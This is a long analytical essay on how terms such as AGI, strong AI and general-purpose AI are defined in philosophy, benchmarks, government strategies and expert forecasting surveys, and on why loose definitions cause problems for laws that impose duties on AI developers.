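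Philosophers replied in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. Like Searle's Chinese Room, this is an objection to inferring a mind from behaviour, and it matters little to someone who only wants to know what the system can do. Daniel Story's objection is harder to avoid. The Comment defines AGI by what humans can do, but dismisses the demand that AGI have a body as "anthropocentric bias". If controlling a body is a human cognitive ability, as Story thinks, the Comment can't consistently define AGI by human abilities and also call it bias when critics do the same.

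*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Comment, points out that the Comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The two phrases can set very different standards. A ten-year-old has general intelligence in the everyday sense, but a machine that only matched a ten-year-old would be far from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's definition of AGI requires. The Comment may well be right about general intelligence without showing that any system meets that definition. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than those the Comment discussed, scored only 7.8% on the Standard harness, at games that members of the public could solve.

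Aguilera Briones tried to show what disputes like this depend on by judging one claim under several families of definition. The claim, which he wrote himself to represent a common line of argument, was that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. "Current" refers to the systems in his sources from 2024 and 2025.

| Family | What it counts | Does it support the claim? |
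|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at chosen tasks | It can, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human workers | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Capability levels | Position on a grid such as Google DeepMind's | No, the systems were only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | Matching an educated adult's whole profile | No, mainly because of memory |
| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No, the best 2025 entry scored 24% |

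He also considered the view that AGI has no single useful definition, which gives no verdict. He found that the claim uses the same comparison as *A Definition of AGI*, a "well-educated adult", but doesn't accept that paper's requirement to match the adult in every area. The comparison makes the claim sound demanding, but it succeeds only because the claimant can choose the tasks.

The preprint is better evidence that definitions can produce different verdicts than that these verdicts are right. One person chose, grouped and scored the definitions. He checked the result by regrouping them himself, and he acknowledges that this was not an independent test and that other people still need to apply the method. The evidence is also out of date. Astra's results undermine the 24% as a reason for saying no, so anyone who still says no on grounds of skill acquisition needs a different reason. ARC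 Prize still says no because its test covers too little, not because the machine's score is too low.

### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. People once needed training and concentration to do long calculations, but few people now think a pocket calculator is intelligent. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0, "No AI". *A Definition of AGI* describes AGI as a constantly moving goalpost, because the criteria shift as machines master tasks that seemed to need a human mind.

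The same kind of Turing test result has led to opposite conclusions about AGI. Morris and colleagues observed that modern language models pass some versions of the test and concluded that passing it must not be enough to establish AGI. The *Nature* Comment treats a pass as evidence that human-level intelligence has arrived. No fact about the models could settle which conclusion is right.

Raising the bar is sometimes fair. It was once reasonable to guess that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it without being able to do anything else, so the guess was wrong and chess was a bad test. Morris and colleagues distrusted the Turing test because it often shows how easy people are to fool, and that objection holds regardless of who has passed. Critics are more credible when they state a test's limits before anyone passes it. By that standard,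 ARC Prize did nothing wrong in September, because it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

A company would still not know when its legal duties began. ARC Prize has a definition of AGI but no score that would satisfy it, and it is already considering what its next tests should measure. If a statute imposed duties on developers of "AGI" and left the meaning to expert opinion, experts could raise the standard with every new model, and the duties might never begin. But if an agency accepted the *Nature* Comment, the duties would have begun before Astra existed.

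### What a legal test would need

To prevent this, a law would have to fix the tasks, the way of combining the results and the pass mark before anyone tests a system. It could allow for better tests later under the sensible conditions Aguilera Briones suggests, which are to keep a record of changes, keep old results interpretable and apply new rules only to future cases. ARC Prize numbers the versions of its test and explains its revisions in public, but a score on one version still isn't comparable with a score on the next.

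The law would also have to specify the harness and the effort setting, because a legal duty would give developers a reason to score low. A company that wants publicity will advertise Astra's 99.9%. If a score of 50% brought inspections and fees, the same company could submit Astra on the Standard harness at low effort and truthfully report 17.5%. So a regulator should probably use the highest score it can get with any tools the company supplies. But if Strands Agents is right about Opus 5, software from another firm could also push a model over the threshold without its developer doing anything, and the law would have to specify who is then responsible.

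Somebody other than the developer would have to run the test, on questions the developer hasn't seen. *A Definition of AGI* warns that companies sometimes train their models on material very close to the test. It also relies on people to do their own grading, so they can reach different totals. That flexibility makes its tasks harder to game but gives a company an obvious ground for appeal. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Their employer builds models that such a test would rate. That doesn't make their proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to have the final say over it.

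Results also vary between runs. Suppose the threshold is the 50th percentile of adults, and repeated tests put a system at the 52nd, give or take four points. The system could be above or below the threshold, so the law needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof. A rule meant to prevent disasters might reasonably impose the duty unless the developer can show that the system is below the threshold. If the penalty is criminal, a court would presumably require the prosecution to prove that the system is above it.

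No approach described here meets all these conditions. ARC Prize comes closest in some respects, since it runs its own test and has a measured human baseline, but it tests one kind of learning and says that a pass doesn't establish AGI. Even a test that met every condition could be the wrong one for a law against engineered pandemics because, as *A Definition of AGI* notes, an AI able to produce the pathogen might arrive before AGI.

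## How policy documents treat the terms as synonyms

Governments have mostly not tried to write such a test. Their strategies and expert papers tend to cover very capable AI in a short passage on terminology that often gives two or three of the terms the same meaning.

The Norwegian Government's *What is AI?*, part of its national AI strategy, treats two of the terms as synonyms. It uses "artificial general intelligence" for AI that resembles human intelligence, then adds that people often call this "strong AI". This describes common usage accurately but omits that "strong AI" originally named a claim about minds.

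Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI includes 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. He found that people use "strong AI", "AGI" and "human-level AI" both inconsistently and interchangeably. AGI alone has about twenty definitions in his appendix based on what a system can do, plus three based on economics. Different terms can also have such similar definitions that few readers could tell them apart without the labels. For example, one of his definitions of human-level AI is an AI that can match humans in every, or nearly every, sphere of intellectual activity, and one of his definitions of AGI is an AI that could understand or learn any intellectual task a human can.

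Using the terms interchangeably causes more confusion because each term also has many definitions. If interchangeable use were the only fault, one agreed definition would settle the meaning of all three. But an author who replaces "human-level AI" with "AGI" to avoid repetition introduces another twenty possible meanings. Maas collected definitions but didn't count how often policy documents swap the terms, so his review can't show how common the practice is.

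### "Strong" as a level of ability

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) sorts AI researchers by whether they pursue "strong" or "weak" AI. Strong AI means systems that match or exceed human intellectual capabilities. Weak AI focuses on solving specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science. The government chose the weak approach and listed five areas of work, including automated proofs, pattern recognition and robotics.

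The German government uses Searle's two labels with new meanings. Weak AI, which for Searle was a way of studying the mind, becomes a kind of engineering. Strong AI now requires ability rather than a mind, so the worker from the earlier example, which does every job and understands nothing, would probably count as strong. The only trace of the old dispute is that the government put "understanding" in inverted commas when it listed the analysis of language among its five areas.

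The German original, which the Federal Government presented to the Bundestag, is slightly closer to Searle. In it, strong AI is the thesis that AI systems can have the same intellectual skills as humans or even surpass them. Searle's strong AI was also a thesis, but about minds rather than skills. In the official English version, the phrase describes the systems themselves.

A month later, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), an independent body that the European Commission had set up that June, released a draft of *A definition of AI* (2018). One passage has the heading "Narrow (or weak) and general (or strong) AI". The group defined a general AI system as one that can perform most activities that humans can do, and a narrow one as a system that can perform one or a few specific tasks. It described "weak" and "strong" as terms from the early days of AI, implying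 that only the words had changed. But Searle's paper distinguishing strong from weak AI appeared 25 years after the proposal that named the field.

The draft then lists capabilities that researchers would need to build before achieving general AI, including common-sense reasoning, the ability of a machine to define its own purpose, and self-awareness. Self-awareness is a mental property, although the group had defined general AI entirely by what it does. AI HLEG (2019) revised the draft in light of comments and published the final version the following April.

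Other texts use "strong AI" for different standards. France's Villani Mission (2021) describes it as able to match and even outperform human capabilities in all fields. An undated fact sheet from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung ties "strong (general) AI" to developing a "superintelligence" that outdoes humans. But the aims it then lists include planning, learning and communicating in natural language, which existing chatbots can do to some degree.

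| Source | Terms it equates | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| German Federal Government | None; it uses only "strong AI" | Have the same intellectual capabilities as humans, or greater ones |
| AI HLEG, 2018 draft | General AI, strong AI | Perform most activities that humans can do |
| Villani Mission | None; it uses only "strong AI" | Match or outperform humans in all fields |
| Norwegian Government | AGI, strong AI | Resemble human intelligence |
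| Bertelsmann Stiftung | General AI, strong AI | Lead to a "superintelligence" that outdoes humans |

A system that could do 80% of what humans do would be strong AI under the EU experts' definition but not under the French mission's. A system with a brilliant intellect but no body would be strong AI under Germany's definition, while its status under the EU draft would depend on whether most human activities are physical.

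### General AI and general-purpose AI

The word "general" causes a similar problem. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, from a long-running study at Stanford University, uses "general AI" for systems with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence, and notes that some in the field call the effort to build them AGI. "General-purpose AI" usually means something much more modest. One definition in the Institute for Law & AI's review requires only that a system can accomplish a range of distinct tasks, or be adapted to do so, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. A model that translates menus, summarises emails and writes simple code could qualify even if it did all three badly. The EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models doesn't require human-level performance either.

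The expert group's two categories make this confusion easy. The menu model does more than "one or few specific tasks" but far less than most of what humans can do, so it is neither narrow nor general. A reader who knows only those two categories has to choose one. If he calls the model "general", he may conclude that the EU already regulates AI as capable as people. If he assumes that general-purpose AI must mean human-level AI, he may conclude that the rules cover nothing that exists.

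The second mistake could be expensive. Suppose a small company adapts a language model and its director reads that Brussels has new rules for "general AI". She knows her product is nowhere near human level, so she doesn't call a lawyer. A court would reject her argument under the Act's definition, but by then she would have missed the deadline for any duty the Act placed on her.

The main ISO/IEC definition of AGI is close to general-purpose AI, since the menu model fails to meet it only if its work is too poor to be "satisfactory". The stronger ISO/IEC sense is much further from general-purpose AI. So whether substituting one term for the other is an error depends on which definition of AGI the author had in mind, and authors who treat the terms as synonyms rarely mention one.

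### A Chinese phrase with several translations

English-speaking readers of Chinese policy have this problem even before they reach a definition, because the Chinese term can be translated in several ways. The usual Chinese for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* is "artificial intelligence", but *tongyong* can mean "general", "universal" or "general-purpose", and it is also the first word of the Chinese for "general-purpose computer". Translators have to choose between meanings that the Chinese author could leave open, and they have rendered the phrase as "AGI", "general AI" and "general-purpose AI".

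The Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top policymaking body, published a summary of its meeting of 28 April 2023 that called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, to an environment for innovation and to preventing risks. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the summary is too short to show which the Politburo meant. China's leaders had endorsed either an attempt to build human-level machines or the kind of technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

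The 21 measures that Beijing's city government issued the next month are more informative, because they show what officials wanted to support. They cover computing power, data, technical work on models, applications and a tolerant approach to regulation. One heading gives large models, which already existed, as an example of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The document also encourages research into new routes to it, including robotics and brain-inspired systems. That sounds more like the pursuit of AGI, so neither translation seems to fit every passage.

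This usage probably does no harm in Beijing, because a company can get computing power for a large model without anyone deciding whether the model is AGI. The risk is greater abroad, where an American official who sees only a translated title containing "artificial general intelligence" could think that a policy supporting data centres and chatbots is a programme to build human-level machines, and recommend a response on that basis.

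### Equivocation

The American official's mistake is *equivocation*, which means using a word in one sense in the evidence and in another in the conclusion. An example is the argument that feathers are light and light travels at 300,000 kilometres a second, so feathers do too. The error is easy to see there because the two meanings of "light" are far apart, but it is hard to see with "strong AI" because the term's meanings are close.

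Suppose that a country copies the wording of the EU draft and requires a licence for "general AI". The regulator writes to the company that built the worker, and the company replies with an argument:

1. The licence requirement applies only to general AI.
2. General AI is the same thing as strong AI.
3. Strong AI must be self-aware.
4. The worker is not self-aware.
5. Therefore, the worker is not general AI and needs no licence.

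The conclusion follows if "strong AI" means the same thing in lines 2 and 3, but no single meaning makes both lines true. If it means a system that can perform most human activities, line 2 is true by definition, but line 3 has no support, because a definition based on activities doesn't mention self-awareness. If it means a system with a mind, line 3 becomes plausible, but line 2 is false, since the worker shows how a system could do everything humans do without having a mind.

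The EU experts included self-awareness in their list of capabilities needed to *achieve* general AI, and the company's lawyer could cite this. But the natural reading is that the experts were predicting that engineers won't get a machine to do most human activities without self-awareness. If the worker does them without it, the worker would still be general AI, just as an aeroplane is a flying machine even if an inventor once predicted that flying machines would need flapping wings. The worker would then be evidence that the experts had predicted badly.

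The company could also argue in the other direction. It could say that the worker is general AI because it performs most human activities, that general AI is strong AI, and that the worker therefore has a mind of its own. The company could then tell a court that the worker, not the company, is to blame for a disastrous decision. It could thus use the same two synonyms to try to avoid needing a licence in one case and paying damages in the other.

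### What researchers and policymakers mean by "AI"

Some of the confusion may start with the definition of AI itself. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young et al., 2019) compares how AI researchers and policy documents define the term. It divides definitions into those that compare machines with human thought or behaviour and those that describe reasoning correctly or achieving specified goals.

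Krafft and colleagues ran two surveys of researchers in 2019, recruiting mainly through mailing lists. Only 18 of the 98 researchers in the first survey wrote their own definition of AI, and 72% of these definitions did not rely on a comparison with humans. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose among four sample definitions, and 65% preferred one of the two without the comparison. The team then read 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. Of the definitions they found, 57% emphasised a comparison with humans. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. As a check, the team searched for the word "human", which appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers'.

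Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human abilities draw attention to future machines and away from products already in use. Earlier research had found that city employees did not regard automatic number-plate readers as AI, but 80% of the researchers Krafft and colleagues asked said the readers were AI. A city council could therefore pass a rule on AI that its own staff never applied to number-plate readers.

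That example supports the worry less well than it seems to. One of the study's sample definitions, from the Alan Turing Institute, describes AI as the science of making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans. This compares machines with humans, yet it seems to cover the cameras, because a person needs some intelligence to read a number plate. A definition excludes existing products only if it requires them to match humans across a broad range of tasks. The policy documents are also weak evidence of what legislators think now, because all of them predate ChatGPT and some came from companies and campaigning organisations rather than governments.

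The study suggests why "AI" and "human-level AI" can be hard to distinguish. If a document defines ordinary AI by its similarity to human intelligence, the two differ only in their degree of similarity, which few documents specify.

Definitions of newer terms have problems too. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven laws, guidelines and other frameworks that bear on "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and concluded that the resulting definitions are both overbroad and underinclusive. The European Data Protection Supervisor, for example, uses "agentic AI" only for a system that coordinates several others and calls a system working alone an "AI agent". A rule that borrowed this usage would miss a single agent with access to a company's bank account. Osmond and Jego also object to the G7 countries' focus on the most advanced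 models, because an older, smaller model with permission to change a database can act on it, while a large model that only writes text can't act on anything.

These examples are more convincing than the standard the two researchers use to judge accuracy. They based their own definition on documentation from six developers, who have an interest in how regulators define their products. They also criticise officials for treating autonomy as a matter of degree, although their own definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree too.

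### When loose wording is harmless

Loose terms can reasonably be defended. The Institute for Law & AI's review points out that environmental policy and energy policy are meaningful even though people disagree about what "the environment" and "energy" include. Strategy papers often describe their own definitions as rough. AI HLEG called its account "a very crude oversimplification", and the German government began by conceding that no definition of AI is generally valid.

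This defence seems right for a strategy paper. Germany planned to spend around €3 billion on its strategy through 2025, and the paper mentioned strong AI mainly to explain what the strategy was not about. If the paper had used "AGI" or "human-level AI" instead, the five areas of work would presumably have been the same.

The comparison with the environment also shows that this defence does not extend to rules that bind people outside the government, which need exact wording. A ministry can have a policy on the environment without defining the term, but a factory's permit has to specify which substances the factory may release and how much of each. The factory's owner could not comply with an order to avoid harming "the environment", and an inspector could not enforce it fairly. Maas himself warns that duties may be harder to scope correctly if they depend on a broad term like AGI.

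Wording from a strategy can also reach that point without anyone intending it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre took the expert group's definition of AI as the starting point for an operational one. The University of Bergen's *What is artificial intelligence?* presents the same definition as one that European countries could agree on, and Norway's strategy borrowed the group's diagram of the field. None of these uses depended on the passage on general and strong AI, but they show how widely such a paper can be reused without its disclaimer.

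If a statute left "strong AI" undefined, a court might well look to official strategies for its ordinary meaning. The company that built the AI worker could cite the French standard of "all fields" and argue that its product did not qualify because it had never, for example, raised a child or won an election. The regulator could cite the EU draft, which requires only "most activities".

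## How forecasts change with the wording of the question

If two terms meant the same thing, swapping one for the other in a survey would produce roughly the same answers. Teams surveying AI researchers have worded "human-level" in several ways, and in one survey the choice of wording changed the forecast by 69 years.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as the point when machines could do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work for which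 being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50% chance by 2047 based on 1,714 answers about tasks, and a 50% chance by 2116 based on 774 answers about occupations. AI Impacts presents both under the heading "Timing of human-level performance", so a reader who wants to know when experts expect human-level AI can take either date from the same page.

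The dates for full automation and high-level machine intelligence should be close together. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and talking to families. Deciding what to do next is also a task. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, no part of the surgeon's job would be left for a person, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

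The researchers who answered about occupations weren't a more sceptical group, except perhaps by luck, because the team split respondents between the questions at random. Something in the questions must have caused most of the gap, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what it was. They suggest several possibilities:

- Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain the gap, many researchers would have to expect a disruption that delays AI by decades.
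- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". However, when the team asked which job would be among the last to go, the largest group of answers named computing and mathematical jobs, not plumbing or building.
- Some respondents may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction not to.
- Before the occupation question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a very hard case may have made "all occupations" sound more distant than "every task" did.

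The last explanation seems at least as good as the others, and researchers could easily test it by asking about occupations without the examples. If it is right, the questions asked alongside a definition can affect forecasts as much as the definition does.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations also appears in the raw answers, so the statistical method did not create it. The survey team fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the answers themselves. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years for every task and 70 years for every occupation. Those who were asked for the probability by a fixed date gave a median of 50% within 40 years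 for every task, but only 10% within 50 years for every occupation.

Adamczewski also found that researchers were split on occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put the chance of full automation near zero and another put it near certainty, so 2116 isn't the view of a typical researcher. The answers about tasks had no such split. If the researchers had only disagreed about how fast the technology would improve, their answers to both questions should have been split, so it is more likely that they understood "full automation" in different ways.

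He found that others report the task figure far more often than the occupation figure, and he proposes combining the two into a single estimate, which has a median of 2073. A single estimate would make it harder to quote only the convenient date, but it mixes answers to two questions that respondents treated as very different, so nobody could say what is supposed to have happened by 2073.

### The gap in other years

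Earlier surveys also found this gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, in which 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away, 77 years after high-level machine intelligence. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years.

Researchers answered the latest edition of the survey in December 2024, but it wasn't published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the 50% date as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The gap had shrunk to 56 years, but the survey team still couldn't explain its size. The answers are also old for such a fast-moving field, since the 1,580 respondents hadn't seen any model released in 2025 or 2026. The team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used for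 recruitment.

### One name for several questions

The term "high-level machine intelligence" has no fixed meaning either. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues discuss the 69-year gap and describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts' question required machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. With the RAND wording, the gap would hardly be surprising, since machines could master most professions long before the last one.

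The wording appears to come from an older survey, which Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and which also used the name "high-level machine intelligence" (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its median forecast was between 2040 and 2050, close enough to 2047 that a reader could easily take the two results as agreement about one event.

The abbreviation HLMI is also ambiguous. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses it for "human-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A chart labelled "HLMI" without a definition could refer to this or another definition.

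### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts submitted by the public, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The two questions differ in several of the choices that a definition of AGI can hide.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) requires one unified system that meets a list of criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person could meet easily. One is passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for convincing judges in conversation. The question about the first general AI system also requires a single system, but the criteria need only be achievable by "at least some humans". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the criteria, the system must have robotic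 skills and pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio and the judges try to expose it as a machine.

Longterm Wiki's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, an undated copy of the Metaculus page, gives a median forecast of 11 April 2028. Its *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a Metaculus copy from 15 March 2026, gives September 2032. The harder criteria added about four years. This comparison is weaker than AI Impacts' because forecasters choose which questions to answer, and the two medians may come from different days.

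*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, criticises the stricter definition as both too hard and too easy to meet. A system could do most office jobs and still fail because robotics is lagging. Another could pass but be unable to do most remote jobs, because it couldn't carry out a long project or produce a new scientific idea. A newspaper that reports the forecast date as the arrival of AGI would probably mislead readers about what the system could do.

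### A panel's forecast of its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

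The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Experts put half of that 80% before 2050 and three-quarters before 2065, so the overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s, although medians from separate answers don't combine exactly. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore omit the condition and put the forecast several years too early.

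Panellists also forecast when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the panel for asking what its members will say instead of what will happen, while noting that such questions can encourage honest answers. Asking about agreement could add years to a forecast. An expert who expects a qualifying system in 2045 might answer 2050 if she thinks her colleagues will keep tightening their criteria, as people tend to do once a machine passes a test.

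Under a looser definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough.

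| What has to happen | Who answered | When | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Every task, as above | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every occupation, as above | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | December 2024 | 2098 |
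| One system passes tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy | About 1,700 forecasters on Metaculus | Undated | April 2028 |
| One system passes harder tests, including robotics | About 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus | March 2026 | September 2032 |
| A panel agrees that a system beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
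| The same | Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | In 3 to 5 years |

### What the wording explains

Wording alone cannot explain all these differences. AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence is in most respects a harder standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, because it includes physical tasks, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. If wording were the only influence, its forecast date should be later, but it is earlier, at 2042 or 2047 compared with 2050. The respondents, the survey dates and the panel's voting rule must account for some of the difference, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

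Dates can also vary a lot when the wording stays the same. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters gave only a 25% chance that a system meeting Metaculus's stricter definition would exist by 2048. In March 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that one would exist by September 2032. Part of the difference is probably due to the release of ChatGPT and later models, and part to Metaculus's forecasters, who seem to be unusually interested in AI.

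Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the respondents to give a year and the other half to give a probability. For the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away when respondents gave a year and 34 years away, twice as long, when they gave a probability. That 17-year difference is much smaller than the 69-year difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, which remains the best evidence that two phrases for "human-level" aren't interchangeable in practice.

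### Writing a forecast into law

A legislature equivocates if it takes a date from one question and a definition from another. Suppose a parliament wants to pay everyone an income once machines can do all jobs. Its advisers read that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2042, and the drafters make 2042 the start date. But that forecast was about tasks. When the question was about occupations, researchers in the same survey gave 2098, so on their forecast the payments would begin 56 years early.

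The opposite mistake would be worse for a safety law. A parliament that relied on the 2098 forecast might give companies decades to prepare for inspections. If the forecast about tasks was right, machines able to do everything better than people could be in use for 56 years before inspections began.

A duty that begins when a system meets the definition avoids some of this risk. But the legislature would still need a forecast to decide when to hire inspectors and how long the law should last. Suppose it sees the 2028 median for weakly general AI and passes an emergency licensing law that expires in 2033, but uses the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI because it looks more rigorous. If both forecasts were exactly right, the law would expire 17 years before the first system that needed a licence.

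## How a definition decides who is bound by a legal duty

A perfectly timed law would still fail if it covered the wrong systems. Suppose the parliament drops the expiry date and passes a law of three sentences. The first requires anyone who develops AGI to report it to an agency before release. The second allows the agency to inspect the offices of anyone who has this duty. The third makes failure to carry out the duty a crime. The term "AGI" appears only in the first sentence, but the other two depend on it. If a company's system isn't AGI, the company doesn't have to report it, its directors have committed no crime, and the inspectors have no special right to enter its offices.

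A law's scope is the range of cases to which it applies. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes four parts of scope: what the law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. In the three-sentence law, the term "AGI" settles what the law regulates and nearly settles whom it binds, because only people who develop AGI have the duty.

A statutory definition can widen or narrow a term's ordinary meaning, as the Institute for Law & AI's review explains. The parliament could write that AGI "includes" groups of programs that work together, or that it "does not include" systems that never leave a laboratory. If it doesn't define the term, courts in many countries use the ordinary meaning, but "AGI" has several ordinary meanings.

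The developer is usually the first to decide whether a system is AGI, because nobody else has the system before release. If the developer's lawyers interpret the definition to exclude it, the agency may never hear of the system. If the agency finds out and disagrees, a court may settle the question years after the release, even though the report was due before it.

### What a legal definition needs

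Schuett drew up six requirements for legal definitions, based on EU law, US law and good drafting practice.

| Requirement | What it means | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Not overinclusive | The definition leaves out cases that the rule has no reason to regulate | Principle of proportionality |
| Not underinclusive | It includes the cases that the rule was made for | Effectiveness |
| Precise | People can determine clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty in the EU, vagueness doctrine in the US |
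| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | The same |
| Practicable | People can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | It still works when the technology changes | Good legislative practice |

The last column matters because breaking a higher rule of law can make a regulation invalid, while poor drafting usually only causes inconvenience. For example, the Treaty on European Union forbids the EU from going further than the treaties' objectives require. A company could invoke this rule to challenge an EU law that covered thousands of harmless products.

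The Institute for Law & AI's review adds that developers should be able to tell in advance whether a definition will cover their model, ideally before they build it. This is difficult if the definition depends on ability, because a company can test a model before releasing it but can only guess what it will be able to do before training it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends tying each element of a definition to something that officials can observe or find in documents, so that they can apply it without deep technical expertise. An element such as "trained on more than a stated amount of data" would meet that standard, unlike "has general intelligence".

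The requirements can also conflict. A law that defined AGI as a score of 60% on one version of one test would be precise, but the definition would soon be out of date. A much vaguer definition, such as "as capable as a human", may never go out of date.

Schuett concluded that existing definitions of plain "AI" were overinclusive, sometimes underinclusive, and vague, but flexible enough. He acknowledged that these judgements were subjective. He doubted that any definition of AGI's generality could meet his requirements, and suggested that lawmakers instead define abilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

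That definition is easier to understand, but it doesn't seem to meet his requirements either. It covers a harmless chess program that improves by playing against itself. It arguably excludes a program that designs a more capable successor without changing itself, although much of the worry about self-improvement is about a chain of such successors.

### Ambiguity and misfit

A definition can fail through *ambiguity*, when people can't tell whom it covers, or through *misfit*, when it clearly covers the wrong cases. A park rule against "large vehicles" is ambiguous because a van might or might not count as large. A rule against vehicles over 3.5 tonnes is clear, but it is a misfit if the town wanted to stop motorcyclists from racing on the paths. Clearer wording fixes ambiguity but not misfit, though it may make the misfit easier to see.

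American export controls on computers are a good example of misfit. In the early 1990s, the US government treated a computer as a "supercomputer" if it could perform at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters could calculate whether a machine met the threshold, so the rule was hardly ambiguous. But processors kept getting faster, and in February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration raised the figure in a final rule, *Computers*. In January 2001, the Clinton administration loosened the controls for the sixth time since 1993, saying that faster processors had made them obsolete (Wagner, *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*).

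Raising the limit didn't solve the other problem, that the rule measured each computer separately. By December 2000, exporters needed a licence to send a computer to a country of concern only if it exceeded 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, called the system ineffective because such a country could exceed the limit by linking many weaker computers that needed no licence. GAO also described MTOPS as an "outdated and invalid" measure. By the time of GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the government had replaced MTOPS with a unit called Weighted TeraFlops.

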